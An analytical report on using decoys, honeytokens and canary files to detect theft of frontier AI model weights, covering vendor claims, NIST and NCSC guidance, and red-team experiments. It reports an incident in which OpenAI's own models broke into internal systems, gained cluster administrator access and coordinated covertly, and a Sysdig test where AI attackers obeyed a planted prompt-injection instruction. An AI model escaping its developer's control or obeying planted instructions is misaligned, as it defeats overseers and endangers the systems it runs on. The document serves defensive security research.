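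NVIDIA's security researchers used this weakness to detect thieves. They registered a unique internet hostname with Thinkst and added a few lines of code to a model file so that loading it would look up that hostname through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A defender puts the file somewhere authorised users are unlikely to go, under a name such as "super_secret_model". When a thief loads it, the lookup reaches Thinkst's server, which alerts the defender. The model still works normally, so the thief has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

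This alert comes late, because the thief has usually copied the file before loading it. It can still reveal a break-in that everything else missed, perhaps before the thief has taken anything but the fake. But it fails if the thief first opens the file on a computer without internet access, which is an easy precaution for a state intelligence service.

Safer file formats rule out this kind of canary. A file in the safetensors format contains the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. The program that loads it runs nothing from the file, so it can't contain the hidden lookup. NVIDIA prefers such formats and offers its canary to organisations that still have to support pickle. A frontier developer gains more from the safer format than from the canary. Continuing to load pickle files would expose the machines that handle the real weights to attack, and a single pickle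 file among hundreds of safetensors files would look suspicious anyway.

A developer that has changed formats can still use fake weights if the storage system raises the alert. The developer fills a safetensors file with meaningless numbers, makes sure no legitimate job needs it, and sets an alert for any attempt to read it. This works with any format and gives the warning when copying starts, not when the thief loads the file. The log must be stored where the intruder can't alter it.

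### Where to put decoys on the route to the weights

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in unusual detail how intruders moved through an AI developer's systems, although the intruders were OpenAI's own models and not a foreign state. The models first took over an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), they then used a flaw in the Linux operating system to gain full control of a machine, collected credentials and exploited badly configured accounts. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster, a group of machines that share work, and had reached secrets stored in the cloud. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials that day, six days after the models had turned back to its internal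 networks.

Cox goes through the published steps of the two break-ins and proposes a decoy for each. He has the benefit of hindsight, and he concedes that a vendor would naturally think so many decoys hard to avoid, but his list is still a useful guide to where to place them. The table combines his suggestions with Grafana Labs' advice and extends them to checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a developer saves during training.

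| Place | Possible decoy | What contact would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories and build systems | An unused cloud key in a settings file or among the stored secrets, different for each repository | Somebody has copied that repository's secrets and is trying them |
| Secret stores, which hold passwords and encryption keys | An entry that appears to unlock an unreleased model | Somebody can read the store and is searching it |
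| Cluster schedulers, which assign jobs to machines | A service account that no job uses, or a unique key inside each job's container | An intruder has got into the cluster, and the key identifies the job they entered through |
| The machines that run the jobs | A key that only the machine's administrator account can read | An intruder has gained full control of that machine |
| Checkpoint storage | A folder named after a model that does not exist | Somebody is looking for weights |
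| Fake checkpoints | A file of realistic size and format, filled with meaningless numbers | Somebody is trying to copy weights |

The administrator-only key makes clever use of ordinary permissions. An intruder with normal rights can't read it, so an alert from it shows the security team where the intruder is and roughly how much access they have gained.

Decoys early on the route to the weights give the defender more time to respond, but an alert near the weights is more alarming. Fake checkpoints are much more useful if the developer limits how much data can leave each day. Without a limit, a thief who reads the fake and real files together could get both out before anyone responds. With a tight limit, the same alert could give the defender weeks or months, and sending out the fake would use up part of the thief's daily allowance.

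A developer that follows the draft SL5 standard would have to adapt some of these decoys. Inside an air-gapped network, a program can't contact AWS or look up an internet hostname, so the alert has to come from the network's own storage and login records.

Krebs on Security describes another kind of tripwire, which raises an alert when somebody runs a particular command. Intruders often run "whoami" when they first get in, to see whose account they have taken over, while ordinary users seldom run it. Strictly speaking, this is monitoring rather than deception, because the command is real. But on a server that stores model weights, where nobody should be exploring by hand, the alert would be nearly as informative as one from a decoy.

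### The chance that an intruder touches a decoy

Suppose a developer's systems contain 400 credentials, and 20 of them are decoys. An intruder who picks one at random has a 95% chance of picking a real one. To try several without touching a decoy, they need the same luck every time, so the probabilities multiply. If d is the share of credentials that are decoys and k is the number the intruder tries, the chance of touching at least one decoy is:

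P = 1 − (1 − d)^k

With d at 0.05, an intruder who tries 30 credentials has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 0.79, probability of touching a decoy. For an intruder who tries three, the probability is 0.14. The formula allows the intruder to pick the same credential twice. Ruling that out raises the probability for 30 tries to 0.80 and leaves the probability for three at 0.14.

| Share of credentials that are decoys | 3 tries | 10 tries | 30 tries |
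|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (20 decoys among 380 real) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10% (about 42 among 380) | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 20% (95 among 380) | 0.49 | 0.89 | Over 0.99 |

If decoys make up 5% of credentials, an intruder would have to try about 14 credentials to face the 50% chance of detection in the earlier example. If intruders try only three, tripwires miss six out of seven of them. The chance that a tripwire alert is real then drops from 2.4% to 0.7%, which is still nearly 90 times the figure for ordinary monitoring. The alerts remain worth investigating, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

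A small expense can also grow quickly. To have an even chance of catching an intruder who tries three credentials, the developer needs about 100 decoys alongside its 380 real credentials, and somebody has to keep track of them all.

The formula assumes that intruders choose credentials at random, but real intruders look for whatever seems useful. They may try a key labelled as access to model storage more often than chance would predict, and a neglected key in an old folder less often. If each of the 20 decoys is three times as tempting as a real credential, the decoys count as 60 in the formula, and the chance of detection within three tries rises from 14% to about 36%. If each is only a fifth as tempting, the chance falls to about 3%. A few well-placed decoys can therefore be more useful than many poorly placed ones.

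Random choice also implies that the intruder can reach all 400 credentials from the start, but an intruder on one laptop may see only a handful. Suppose the developer has 80 machines with five credentials each, and puts its 20 decoys on 20 different machines. Three-quarters of the machines then have no decoy, and an intruder on one of them can try every credential there without setting off an alarm. The developer could instead put a decoy on every machine, or place its few decoys in systems that most routes to the weights pass through.

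The number of tries also depends on the attacker's habits. The Grafana attacker used a tool that checked the stolen credentials automatically, so a single unrecognised decoy among them was enough to trigger an alert. Meer thinks most attackers who find a cloud key will struggle to resist trying it once. But Krebs on Security also quotes Shubham Shah, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break in and report weaknesses), who says canary tokens have made him "very hesitant" to use credentials he finds, so he looks for other ways in. If a state attacker does the same, k is zero and no number of decoy keys will produce an alert, although the attacker will have given up some easy routes. Ferguson-Walter's experiments found that decoys could still affect professionals who expected them, but this formula can't show how far that applies to a patient state team.

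### What AI developers have said about using decoys

At least one frontier developer has said publicly that it uses decoys. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that "deception technology such as honeypots" helps it identify threats, and listed deception technology in its table of security measures. The security standard the report was meant to satisfy calls for "laying traps for potential attackers". The company gave no numbers, locations or results for its decoys.

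Anthropic's standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and broad state campaigns that aren't directed at the company in particular. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, so the company's statement doesn't settle whether decoys work against top-tier state attackers.

Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face attack at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2026. According to Cox's quotes from the talk, OpenAI advised defenders to invest in honeytokens and deception, because an AI attacker that has to wonder whether a credential is a trap will move more slowly. This advice doesn't establish that OpenAI had decoys of its own. The new measures listed in OpenAI's account of the incident later that month include stronger isolation, continuous security testing and closer monitoring of its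 models' reasoning, but no decoys. Tracebit, a vendor, reports that Google DeepMind proposes honeypots for detecting AI agents that act against their developer's wishes. This is only a proposal, and the report is second-hand.

A developer's failure to mention decoys is weak evidence that it has none. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its weights, including egress limits, approval by a second employee and hardware security keys. The list did not include decoys, although the company had mentioned honeypots nine months earlier. Anthropic may have stopped using them or not thought them important enough for a short list. Developers also have a reason to keep the locations of their decoys secret, and may prefer not to mention them at all.

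## The case for a full deception programme, and how far vendors' figures support it

With only a few tripwires, most of the assets an intruder finds are real. Supporters of a full deception programme want to raise the share of decoys by placing them at every stage of the route to the weights, and to replace them often enough that intruders can't learn which ones to avoid. Checking whether an asset is real would then take an intruder time and might set off an alert.

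Suppose an intruder has to get through five stages and has a 30% chance of touching a decoy at each stage where the developer has placed them. With decoys at one stage, 70% of intruders get through unnoticed. With decoys at all five, only 17% do (0.7⁵). But multiplying the chances assumes that an intruder who avoids decoys at one stage is no more likely to avoid them at the next. If half of all intruders have learned to recognise this developer's decoys, that half will pass every stage unnoticed, and 58% of all intruders will get through. A programme therefore needs different kinds of decoy as much as it needs a large number of them. An attacker who learns to recognise one vendor's decoy can avoid a thousand copies of it, and TruffleHog already recognises Thinkst's free keys without trying them.

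Doubt hinders intruders even if they never touch a decoy. If half the passwords in a network are fake, an intruder has to examine about 20 to find ten real ones. The extra work matters little to a top-tier state attacker with a thousand people. The delay matters more, because it gives ordinary monitoring longer to notice the intrusion. The risk of exposure also matters more, since a state whose operation fails may lose its way in and the unpublished software flaws it used. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, applies the same reasoning to the whole country. In a post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, it argues that attackers who chase fake credentials or second-guess their access work more slowly and are more likely to be detected.

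Decoys can also help detect intruders around equipment that cannot run monitoring software. An AI data centre contains network switches and controllers for power and cooling, many of which run only the manufacturer's software. A defender can put a fake controller beside the real ones, so an intruder exploring that part of the network is likely to contact it. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the NCSC found that deception could give defenders visibility into many systems, including "legacy or niche" ones.

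A large programme makes most sense for a target that the same state will attack repeatedly. A developer that expects the same team to return can gain from studying how it works, for example by watching an intruder explore a fake research cluster. MITRE has used deception to learn about attackers. MITRE (2021) recounts that some people asked how it knew so much about an adversary's behaviour when nobody had publicly reported an intrusion there, and that this led into its work on deception.

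### What NIST and MITRE recommend

The closest thing to an official endorsement is NIST's Special Publication 800-172, which sets extra security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. It covers information connected with a critical programme or a high-value asset, which may attract an "advanced persistent threat". The draft of its latest revision, Ross and Pillitteri (2025), *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, defines this as an adversary with the expertise and resources to attack in several ways, who keeps trying over a long period, avoids detection and adapts to the defenders. This definition covers top-tier state attackers, but also weaker ones.

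Requirement 3.13.3e of the 2021 edition covered deception. An earlier draft of it, quoted by the deception vendor Acalvio (2022), told organisations to "confuse and mislead adversaries through a combination of misdirection, tainting, or disinformation". Tainting means planting traceable data, as in SP 800-53. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e*, misdirection sends hostile activity into a fake environment where defenders can watch it safely, while disinformation gives attackers false information about the system or its defences, or makes them doubt the value of what they have stolen.

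Disinformation protects some of an AI developer's secrets better than others. A thief can test a stolen model in an afternoon by asking it questions, so fake weights won't fool anyone for long. A false research note saying that a promising training method failed might delay a rival by months, because checking it takes a lot of computing power. But the same note could mislead the developer's own researchers. Somebody would have to tell them which notes to ignore, and each person who knows could reveal the deception.

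In May 2026, NIST replaced that edition with the final version of the revision, by Pillitteri and Ross (2026). It still includes decoys among its enhanced requirements, according to *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, an overview of the field. But Pillitteri and Ross write that federal agencies are not expected to select every requirement, and that each should choose according to its mission and risk assessment. NIST therefore supports the view that decoys can be worthwhile against advanced attackers, but leaves open whether a particular organisation should pay for them.

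NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, is similarly cautious and puts no figure on any of the benefits. Its commentary on concealment and misdirection, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, says that these techniques "may" confuse adversaries, buy time, and add complexity and management work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings* shows that NIST also calls for decoys to be isolated, so that malicious code caught in them can't spread to real systems, and notes that some uses may need legal advice.

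Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (2026) describes the three goals of MITRE's Engage framework. "Expose" means detecting intruders, "Affect" means disrupting or delaying them, and "Elicit" means studying their techniques in a controlled environment. Tripwires serve the first goal, and most of the extra money in a full deception programme goes towards the other two.

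In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built its first detailed guide to decoys on Engage. The guide assumes that intruders will eventually get a foothold, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*. But its practical advice covers only "Expose", and CISA wrote the guide for small and medium-sized organisations and for defenders new to decoys. A frontier developer with a large security team could do more, but the guide doesn't estimate how much it would gain by doing so. For numbers, the developer would have to turn to the companies that sell deception products.

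### A dwell time of five and a half days

Vendors often claim that deception greatly shortens dwell time. Several of their figures come from a June 2019 survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) of 208 people in North America, most of whom worked in IT or security. Attivo Networks, a deception vendor, commissioned the research and says that it and other vendors sponsored it. Another sponsor, Illusive Networks, published the results in *New Illusive Sponsored Research Finds Deception Technology Reduces Attacker Detection Time* (2019).

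About 55% of respondents' organisations used deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Deception Techniques Cut Dwell Times, Says Report*. Users who considered themselves highly familiar with the technology reported an average dwell time of 5.5 days, compared with 60.9 days reported by non-users. The average among respondents who had discovered an attacker was 31.9 days.

Vendors and the trade press then compared the 5.5 days with several different figures:

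| Where the claim appeared | Dwell time without deception | Reduction claimed | Reduction that the figures give |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA survey, as Attivo reported it | 60.9 days (non-users) | 91% | 91% |
| Later Attivo press release | 78 days ("industry average") | 91% | 93% |
| Trade press, 2020 | 56 days (a median) | 90% | 90% |
| Trade press, 2020 | 207 days (mean time to identify a breach) | 97% | 97% |

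The second row comes from Attivo Networks (2019), which kept the 91% but gave a different starting point. The last two rows come from Security Today's *Cyber Deception Reduces Data Breach Costs by Over 51%* (2020). The article gives a range of 90% to 97%, which is exactly the range produced by comparing 5.5 days with the two general figures it cites. All these claims use the same low figure of 5.5 days, so they are not separate confirmations of the effect, though a reader who met them separately might think they were.

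The survey's dwell time also comes from a favourable subgroup, users who called themselves highly familiar with deception. They presumably include people who run it well and people who like it. The press accounts don't give the size of this group, but only 19% of the roughly 20 security professionals surveyed for SANS's *Breaking Through Deception* (2025) rated themselves highly familiar. If the share was similar among EMA's respondents, the group would contain about 40 people, and only some of them would have found an intruder.

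Organisations that buy deception probably differ from others in other ways too, a problem statisticians call self-selection. In its own announcement, Illusive says that deception is gaining acceptance among "the most forward-leaning security operations teams", and that 70% of the organisations aiming to be at the forefront of security knew the technology well. Such teams may find intruders quickly even without decoys.

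Suppose a strong team takes 10 days to find an intruder and a weak one takes 80, and decoys make no difference to either. If 80% of the deception users are strong teams and 80% of the non-users are weak ones, the users will average 24 days and the non-users 66. The survey would then show a reduction of nearly two-thirds that had nothing to do with decoys. Self-selection this strong would not explain the whole 91% reduction, but a researcher can't tell how much self-selection does explain without comparing teams of similar quality.

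Another weakness of dwell time is that it leaves out intruders who were never found. Suppose two developers each face ten intruders, five careless and five careful. The first relies on decoys, catches the careless five after five days and misses the rest. The second has better monitoring, and catches the careless five after five days and the careful five after 100. The second developer's average dwell time is 52.5 days and the first's is five, so the second looks about ten times worse even though it caught twice as many intruders. This matters a great deal for a developer worried about top-tier state attackers, who are the most likely to be missing from the average.

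In a survey that Attivo ran in 2020, 22% of respondents said they did not track dwell time (Bushell-Embling 2020, *Attackers dwelling in compromised networks for months*).

A less publicised result from EMA's survey is more useful. Of the companies that used deception, 18% learned of breaches from outsiders, compared with 36% of those that didn't. This compares all users with all non-users, a company is likely to remember whether an outsider told it about a breach, and a halving is more believable than a 91% reduction. But the comparison still doesn't correct for self-selection, and it leaves out breaches that nobody found.

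Security Today's headline claim that deception cuts the cost of a data breach by more than 51% is even less relevant to AI developers. An ordinary company's breach costs include notifying customers and repairing systems, but not the loss of a model's weights.

### Alerts that are almost always real

Vendors also promise that decoys produce hardly any false alarms. Rapid7 gives the usual reason, that staff have no need to touch a decoy. Fidelis Security's *Creating Convincing Deception Decoys with Fidelis* goes further and offers "high-fidelity alerts at no risk to you". Both companies are describing their own products, and neither supports the claim with a sample or a comparison with other kinds of alert.

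CISA also expects decoys to generate high-fidelity alerts and reduce alert fatigue, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys*. The reasoning is more credible because CISA doesn't sell decoys, but CISA doesn't provide the missing number either. A buyer would need to know how many alerts each decoy raises in a month, how many of them come from staff or automatic scanners, and how long the team spends checking them.

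These numbers matter more to a full programme than to a few tripwires. In the earlier example of a developer with one intrusion a year, tripwires caused 20 false alarms a year and 2.4% of their alerts were real. A programme with 50 times as many decoys would cause 1,000 false alarms a year if the rate per decoy stayed the same. Even if it caught every intruder, only 0.1% of its alerts would be real. That is still about 12 times the share for ordinary monitoring, but the team would investigate nearly three alerts a day and would get used to dismissing them.

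The increase needn't be that steep. If one scanner touches every decoy in the network, the team can exclude it once and remove hundreds of false alarms. But an intruder who takes over that scanner's account can then explore the network without triggering the decoys' alarms, so someone has to review the exclusions too.

### Decoys against AI-driven attackers

AI systems increasingly carry out attacks themselves, and vendors argue that this makes deception more valuable, because a machine that tries everything quickly may trigger more traps than a person who stops to think. Sysdig, a security company, investigated attacks on a flaw in marimo, a programming tool. Its researchers left a file in a vulnerable system with an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that "every AI-driven operator we tracked did exactly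 that". A human attacker opened the same file twice, recognised the bait and left it alone.

Morin did not say how many operators there were, so "every" could mean as few as three. If all of three attackers took the bait, the true rate could still be well under half, since a 40% rate would produce that result about one time in sixteen. The figure also depends on how Sysdig decided which attackers were AI-driven. If it relied partly on the marker, an AI system that ignored the instruction would have been counted as a human, making the perfect score true by definition.

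The test was also limited to one kind of trap, which worked because the models followed instructions planted in a file, a weakness known as prompt injection. Developers train their models to resist this, and a state could use a better-trained model or tell its model to ignore such text. A decoy password doesn't depend on this weakness, so it might keep working after planted instructions stop working, but Sysdig's result doesn't show whether decoy passwords work. Morin herself warned that a decoy has to match the adversary and that distracting an intruder doesn't contain them.

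Others argue that decoys will waste an AI attacker's resources. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* reports that the US Army is pursuing "agentic deception", which would lure AI-assisted attackers into using up tokens on unimportant parts of a network. The direct cost would be small, since wasting 100 million tokens would cost an attacker $500 at the half a cent per thousand tokens that RAND cited for running a model. Any real benefit would come from delaying the attacker. However, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second, so it might explore many decoys quickly.

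FrenchWeb's *CYBER DECEPTION* (2026) suggests that AI could also help defenders produce more decoys, and more realistic ones, while giving attackers new ways to identify them. If AI made decoys cheaper, that would strengthen the case for planting many of them, but not necessarily for a bigger budget, because the developer could get the same coverage for less money.

### Sponsored guides and market forecasts

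Vendors pay for much of the general literature on deception as well as the surveys. SANS, a security training organisation, published Dickinson's *Implementer's Guide to Deception Technologies* (2020) with sponsorship from Acalvio, Attivo Networks and Fidelis. SANS's prospectus for the guide offered sponsors co-branding and guaranteed them 300 sales leads. A firm that pays for leads is unlikely to keep paying for reports that discourage readers from buying, though sponsorship doesn't make a guide's technical advice wrong.

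Market forecasts do not settle the question, although they can give that impression. Global Insight Services' *Deception Technology Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035* expects sales to grow from $1.9 billion in 2024 to $4.4 billion in 2034, at about 8.1% a year, though those amounts imply nearer 8.8%. Another forecast puts 2024 sales at $3.11 billion and annual growth at over 17%. Its sales figure is more than 60% higher for a year that has already ended, which suggests that the two forecasts count different products.

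The firm sells its report for $4,750 to $6,750, mainly to people with a commercial interest in the market. The report has no sample or comparison group for judging whether deception works, because sales figures record what customers bought, not whether it caught anyone. The evidence that deception is popular is also mixed. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* notes that larger companies acquired four of five leading deception vendors in 2021 and 2022, including Attivo and Illusive, and quotes a Forrester analyst who said the technology never reached "escape velocity on its own". Yet investors put $20 million into Tracebit in March 2026.

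### The National Cyber Security Centre's trials

The NCSC set out to collect better evidence. UKAuthority reported at the launch that it wanted to know how well deception reveals intruders already inside a network, how well it keeps revealing new ones, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know a country uses deception widely. The NCSC planned a national deployment of at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million honeytokens.

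It reported its first lessons in December 2025, in a post called "Cyber deception trials: what we've learned so far". The work involved 121 UK organisations, 14 commercial providers and ten product trials, in settings that ranged from cloud systems to industrial equipment. The NCSC drew five lessons:

1. Outcomes are hard to measure. Most organisations thought deception could offer real value, particularly for finding new kinds of threat, but they lacked figures to show what it had achieved. Without a clear strategy and the right data, the tools risked producing noise.
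2. The industry uses its terms inconsistently, so buyers struggle to work out what a vendor is offering. The NCSC plans to standardise the vocabulary.
3. Organisations lack impartial advice, real-world case studies and assurance that the tools work safely. Many don't know where to start.
4. Badly configured tools can miss threats, give a false sense of security and even create openings for attackers. Defenders have to keep adjusting them as their networks change.
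5. About 90% of the organisations would not publicly announce that they use deception, although some research suggests that attackers who believe they face it become less confident.

If vendors could easily show that decoys cut dwell time by 91%, a government programme with 14 of them taking part should have found usable figures, but it did not. It may have been too early to measure this, since a well-defended organisation can go a long time without an intruder. The participants believe that deception offers value, but their belief is closer to customer survey evidence than to a measured result.

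Decoys that raise no alerts may have stopped working, and the resulting false sense of security would be especially damaging for an AI developer. A programme's budget should therefore include upkeep from the start. Fidelis's promise of "no risk" is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's warning that a decoy can let an attacker in.

The fifth lesson implies a choice that supporters of large programmes often overlook. A developer can keep its decoys secret, so that intruders don't look out for them and are easier to catch, or it can let intruders know or suspect that decoys are there, so that doubt slows them down. It could announce that it uses deception and keep the details secret, as Anthropic did in 2025. An announcement might create some of that doubt even if the programme behind it were small, which would weaken the case for spending more.

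Readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the trials than the findings support. *Beyond the Perimeter*, by Horizon3.ai, a security vendor that took part, calls them "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The NCSC saw "a compelling case for increasing the use of cyber deception" but added that it is "not a magic fix". The agency has published lessons from the deception trials but no detection rates. By contrast, it published a full report, *Active Cyber Defence 2 ASM experiment*, on an earlier experiment in the same programme with products that find an organisation's exposed systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary of the agency's review of 3 November 2026, lists several newer defence projects but no further results from the trials.

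The NCSC did not measure whether deception works against top-tier state attackers, and its published results don't include any AI developer. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from the 121 organisations about how hard decoys are to run, but very little about how often decoys would catch the attackers it fears most.

### A trial that could test the claims

A better trial would hire attackers, so that the researchers know about every intrusion, including those the defenders miss. The UK is setting up a scheme to approve companies that could supply them. According to Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme* (2026), these companies imitate realistic attacks on high-risk organisations, in exercises that typically last 8 to 12 weeks and follow no fixed script.

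Researchers would recruit organisations with similar security and randomly assign them to two groups. One would receive a deception programme, and the other would receive the same amount of money for ordinary monitoring or stronger access control, since comparing decoys with nothing would only show that spending helps. Random assignment would remove the self-selection in EMA's survey. Each attack team would try to copy a harmless file the size of a frontier model, and the researchers would tell half the teams to expect decoys. Controlled experiments with red teams have tested parts of this design on a smaller scale.

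The researchers should also decide before the trial what they will count:

| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| Shorter dwell time | Days from entry to detection in every exercise, with missed intruders recorded as undetected to the end |
| Few false alarms | Alerts that staff or ordinary software set off, per decoy and per month, and the hours spent on them |
| Higher costs for attackers | The attackers' working hours, the routes they abandoned and how close they got to the file |
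| Success against AI-driven attackers | The same results for AI systems, with the number of attempts and the models used |
| No added risk | Any decoy that helped an attacker get further |

If deception really cut dwell time from 60 days to five or six, ten exercises in each group would be enough to show it. Vendors that pay for surveys could probably afford to take part in a trial of that size. Researchers would need about 40 exercises in each group to show reliably a more modest effect, such as decoys raising the chance of catching an intruder from 50% to 80%. At 8 to 12 weeks per exercise, that is 12 to 18 years of work for a single team of attackers, so only a government or a group of companies could run it.

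A single AI developer could still learn something useful by running a few exercises on separate research clusters and publishing the results, including the failures. The results would apply only partly to top-tier state attackers, because a programme that catches commercial attackers might still miss a state team with time to study which servers the researchers really use. But a programme that commercial attackers defeat in twelve weeks would probably fail against a state too.

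## Whether decoys work on skilled attackers who expect them

A sceptic can accept that decoys catch criminals and careless intruders, and still doubt that they would catch a top-tier state attacker. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Top-tier state attackers expect decoys.
2. An attacker who expects decoys can recognise them, or can take a route that has none.
3. Therefore decoys catch only weaker intruders.

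It is very plausible that skilled attackers expect decoys, because RAND and MITRE publicly recommend them, Anthropic has said that it uses them, and a state can buy a commercial deception product and study it. But an attacker who expects decoys in a network doesn't yet know which servers are decoys.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Controlled experiments can test whether people who expect decoys recognise them, but whether an attacker can avoid decoys altogether depends more on how they get in and whom they know inside the company. The argument also ignores how caution hinders the attacker, which is the subject of most of the experimental evidence.

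### One team in four exercises

Ferguson-Walter, who studies deception for the US National Security Agency, describes a pilot study of a red team, a group of professionals who attack a network to report its weaknesses. She and her colleagues followed the three-member team through four exercises, held about six months apart on a working research network.

In the first exercise, the testers didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines and drew 83% of the attacks. The average decoy drew about 21 times as many attacks as the average real machine. When their attacks failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools, not the machines.

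Before the second exercise, the researchers told the testers about the decoys. The testers still couldn't pick them out, but they grew wary of the old Windows XP machines they had attacked before and turned to newer ones. Both kinds included decoys. In the third exercise, the researchers again said there were decoys, although they had removed them all. The testers spent a lot of time looking for decoys, confidently labelled some real machines as fake, and never concluded that there were none.

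For the fourth exercise, the team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but because they now knew what triggered an alert, they avoided detection. To do so, they had to fall back on slower, older methods.

That last exercise is the best experimental support for the sceptic. Three people stayed hidden once they had the manual, and a state could obtain the same manual. They worked more slowly, which helps a defender who has another way of detecting them, but a state operation with years available can go slowly. The evidence is weak for either side because it comes from one team that had already encountered the decoys in earlier exercises.

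It does support the case for varying decoys and changing them often, as Major, Souza and colleagues advise in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021).

### The Tularosa study

The researchers then ran a much larger experiment, which Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe in *The Tularosa Study*. As far as they know, it was the largest of its kind on professional red teamers. It had 139 participants, and the main analysis covers 123 of them.

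Each tester worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. They played a state-style hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without spoiling later operations. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but could not be broken into. Some testers in each half also read in their instructions that "There may be deception on the network," which made four groups in all.

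The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and asked the testers to report their findings in a chat program as they went. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The table gives three measures of how far the testers got. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a software flaw, and EternalBlue is a well-known Windows exploit that worked on several of the real machines.

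| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who copied out valuable files | 9 (26%) | 4 (14%) | 4 (13%) | 2 (7%) |

Testers who faced no decoys reported about three times as many successful exploits as those who did. If decoys made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 1% of the time (p = 0.011). The evidence on stolen files is weaker. Thirteen of 63 testers who faced no decoys copied out valuable files, compared with 6 of 60 who did (p = 0.055). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call this result "approaching significance" in one place and significant in another.

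The researchers also ran many comparisons and reported only the significant ones, some of which may be due to chance. In two cases they give a p-value below 0.01 next to a test statistic that implies about 0.03. They also report a combined average of 1.4 successful exploits for the two decoy groups, which doesn't fit the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9. Still, the results point in the same direction from choosing targets to stealing files, and that overall pattern deserves more trust than any single figure.

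Some of the slowdown may not have come from deception. Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of machines the testers had to search, and no group faced 50 extra real machines for comparison. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges this and replies that defenders do add decoys to networks in practice, so the extra searching is part of how decoys work. That is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't establish how much of the slowdown came from deception rather than extra searching.

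Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This was due in large part to the number of decoys. Half the machines were fake, and a single packet of data sent to any of them raised an alert. By the coverage formula used earlier for planted credentials, an attacker who picked three assets at random in such a network would touch a decoy 88% of the time, compared with 14% in a network where 5% of the assets are fake. An AI developer with only a few tripwires is therefore unlikely to catch every attacker.

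Decoys were the target of 52% of the commands that named a machine's address, close to the 50% that blind choice would produce. This result is more useful for assessing the sceptic's second premise, because the testers evidently couldn't tell decoys from real machines. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester, who had been warned, also mistook several real machines for decoys.

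### What the warning changed

A sceptic would predict that testers who knew about possible deception would touch fewer decoys. Among the 60 testers whose networks contained decoys, the results were mixed:

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first decoy alert, average | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Decoys chosen as targets in the main attack tool, average | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds, average | 12,090 | 19,668 |
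| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The warning made the testers easier to detect on the first three measures. Many seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Testers who had read the warning, with or without decoys on their network, also took longer to aim the main attack tool at a real machine. They averaged 175 minutes, compared with 129 for testers who had not read it, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.072).

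In the last row, by contrast, the warning halved the share of testers who tried to log in to a decoy, from 73% to 37%. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned testers made less progress, not that they were avoiding decoys in general, since they kept setting off other decoy alerts all day. Whatever the reason, the drop matters to an AI developer whose tripwires are mostly fake passwords and keys. A decoy that raises an alert only when somebody tries to log in would have caught about half the share of warned testers that it caught of unwarned ones.

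Caution also made the testers less likely to use a stolen administrator account. Ferguson-Walter reports that 53% of testers with no decoys and no warning tried to use one, compared with 25% of those with both decoys and a warning. This fits the penetration tester's comment that canary tokens make him hesitate to use credentials he finds.

The dissertation *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* reanalysed more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from the study. It supports the finding that decoys work better on attackers who know about them, and suggests that the effect lasts. This adds confidence in the original analysis, but it is not a second experiment because the data come from the same testers and network.

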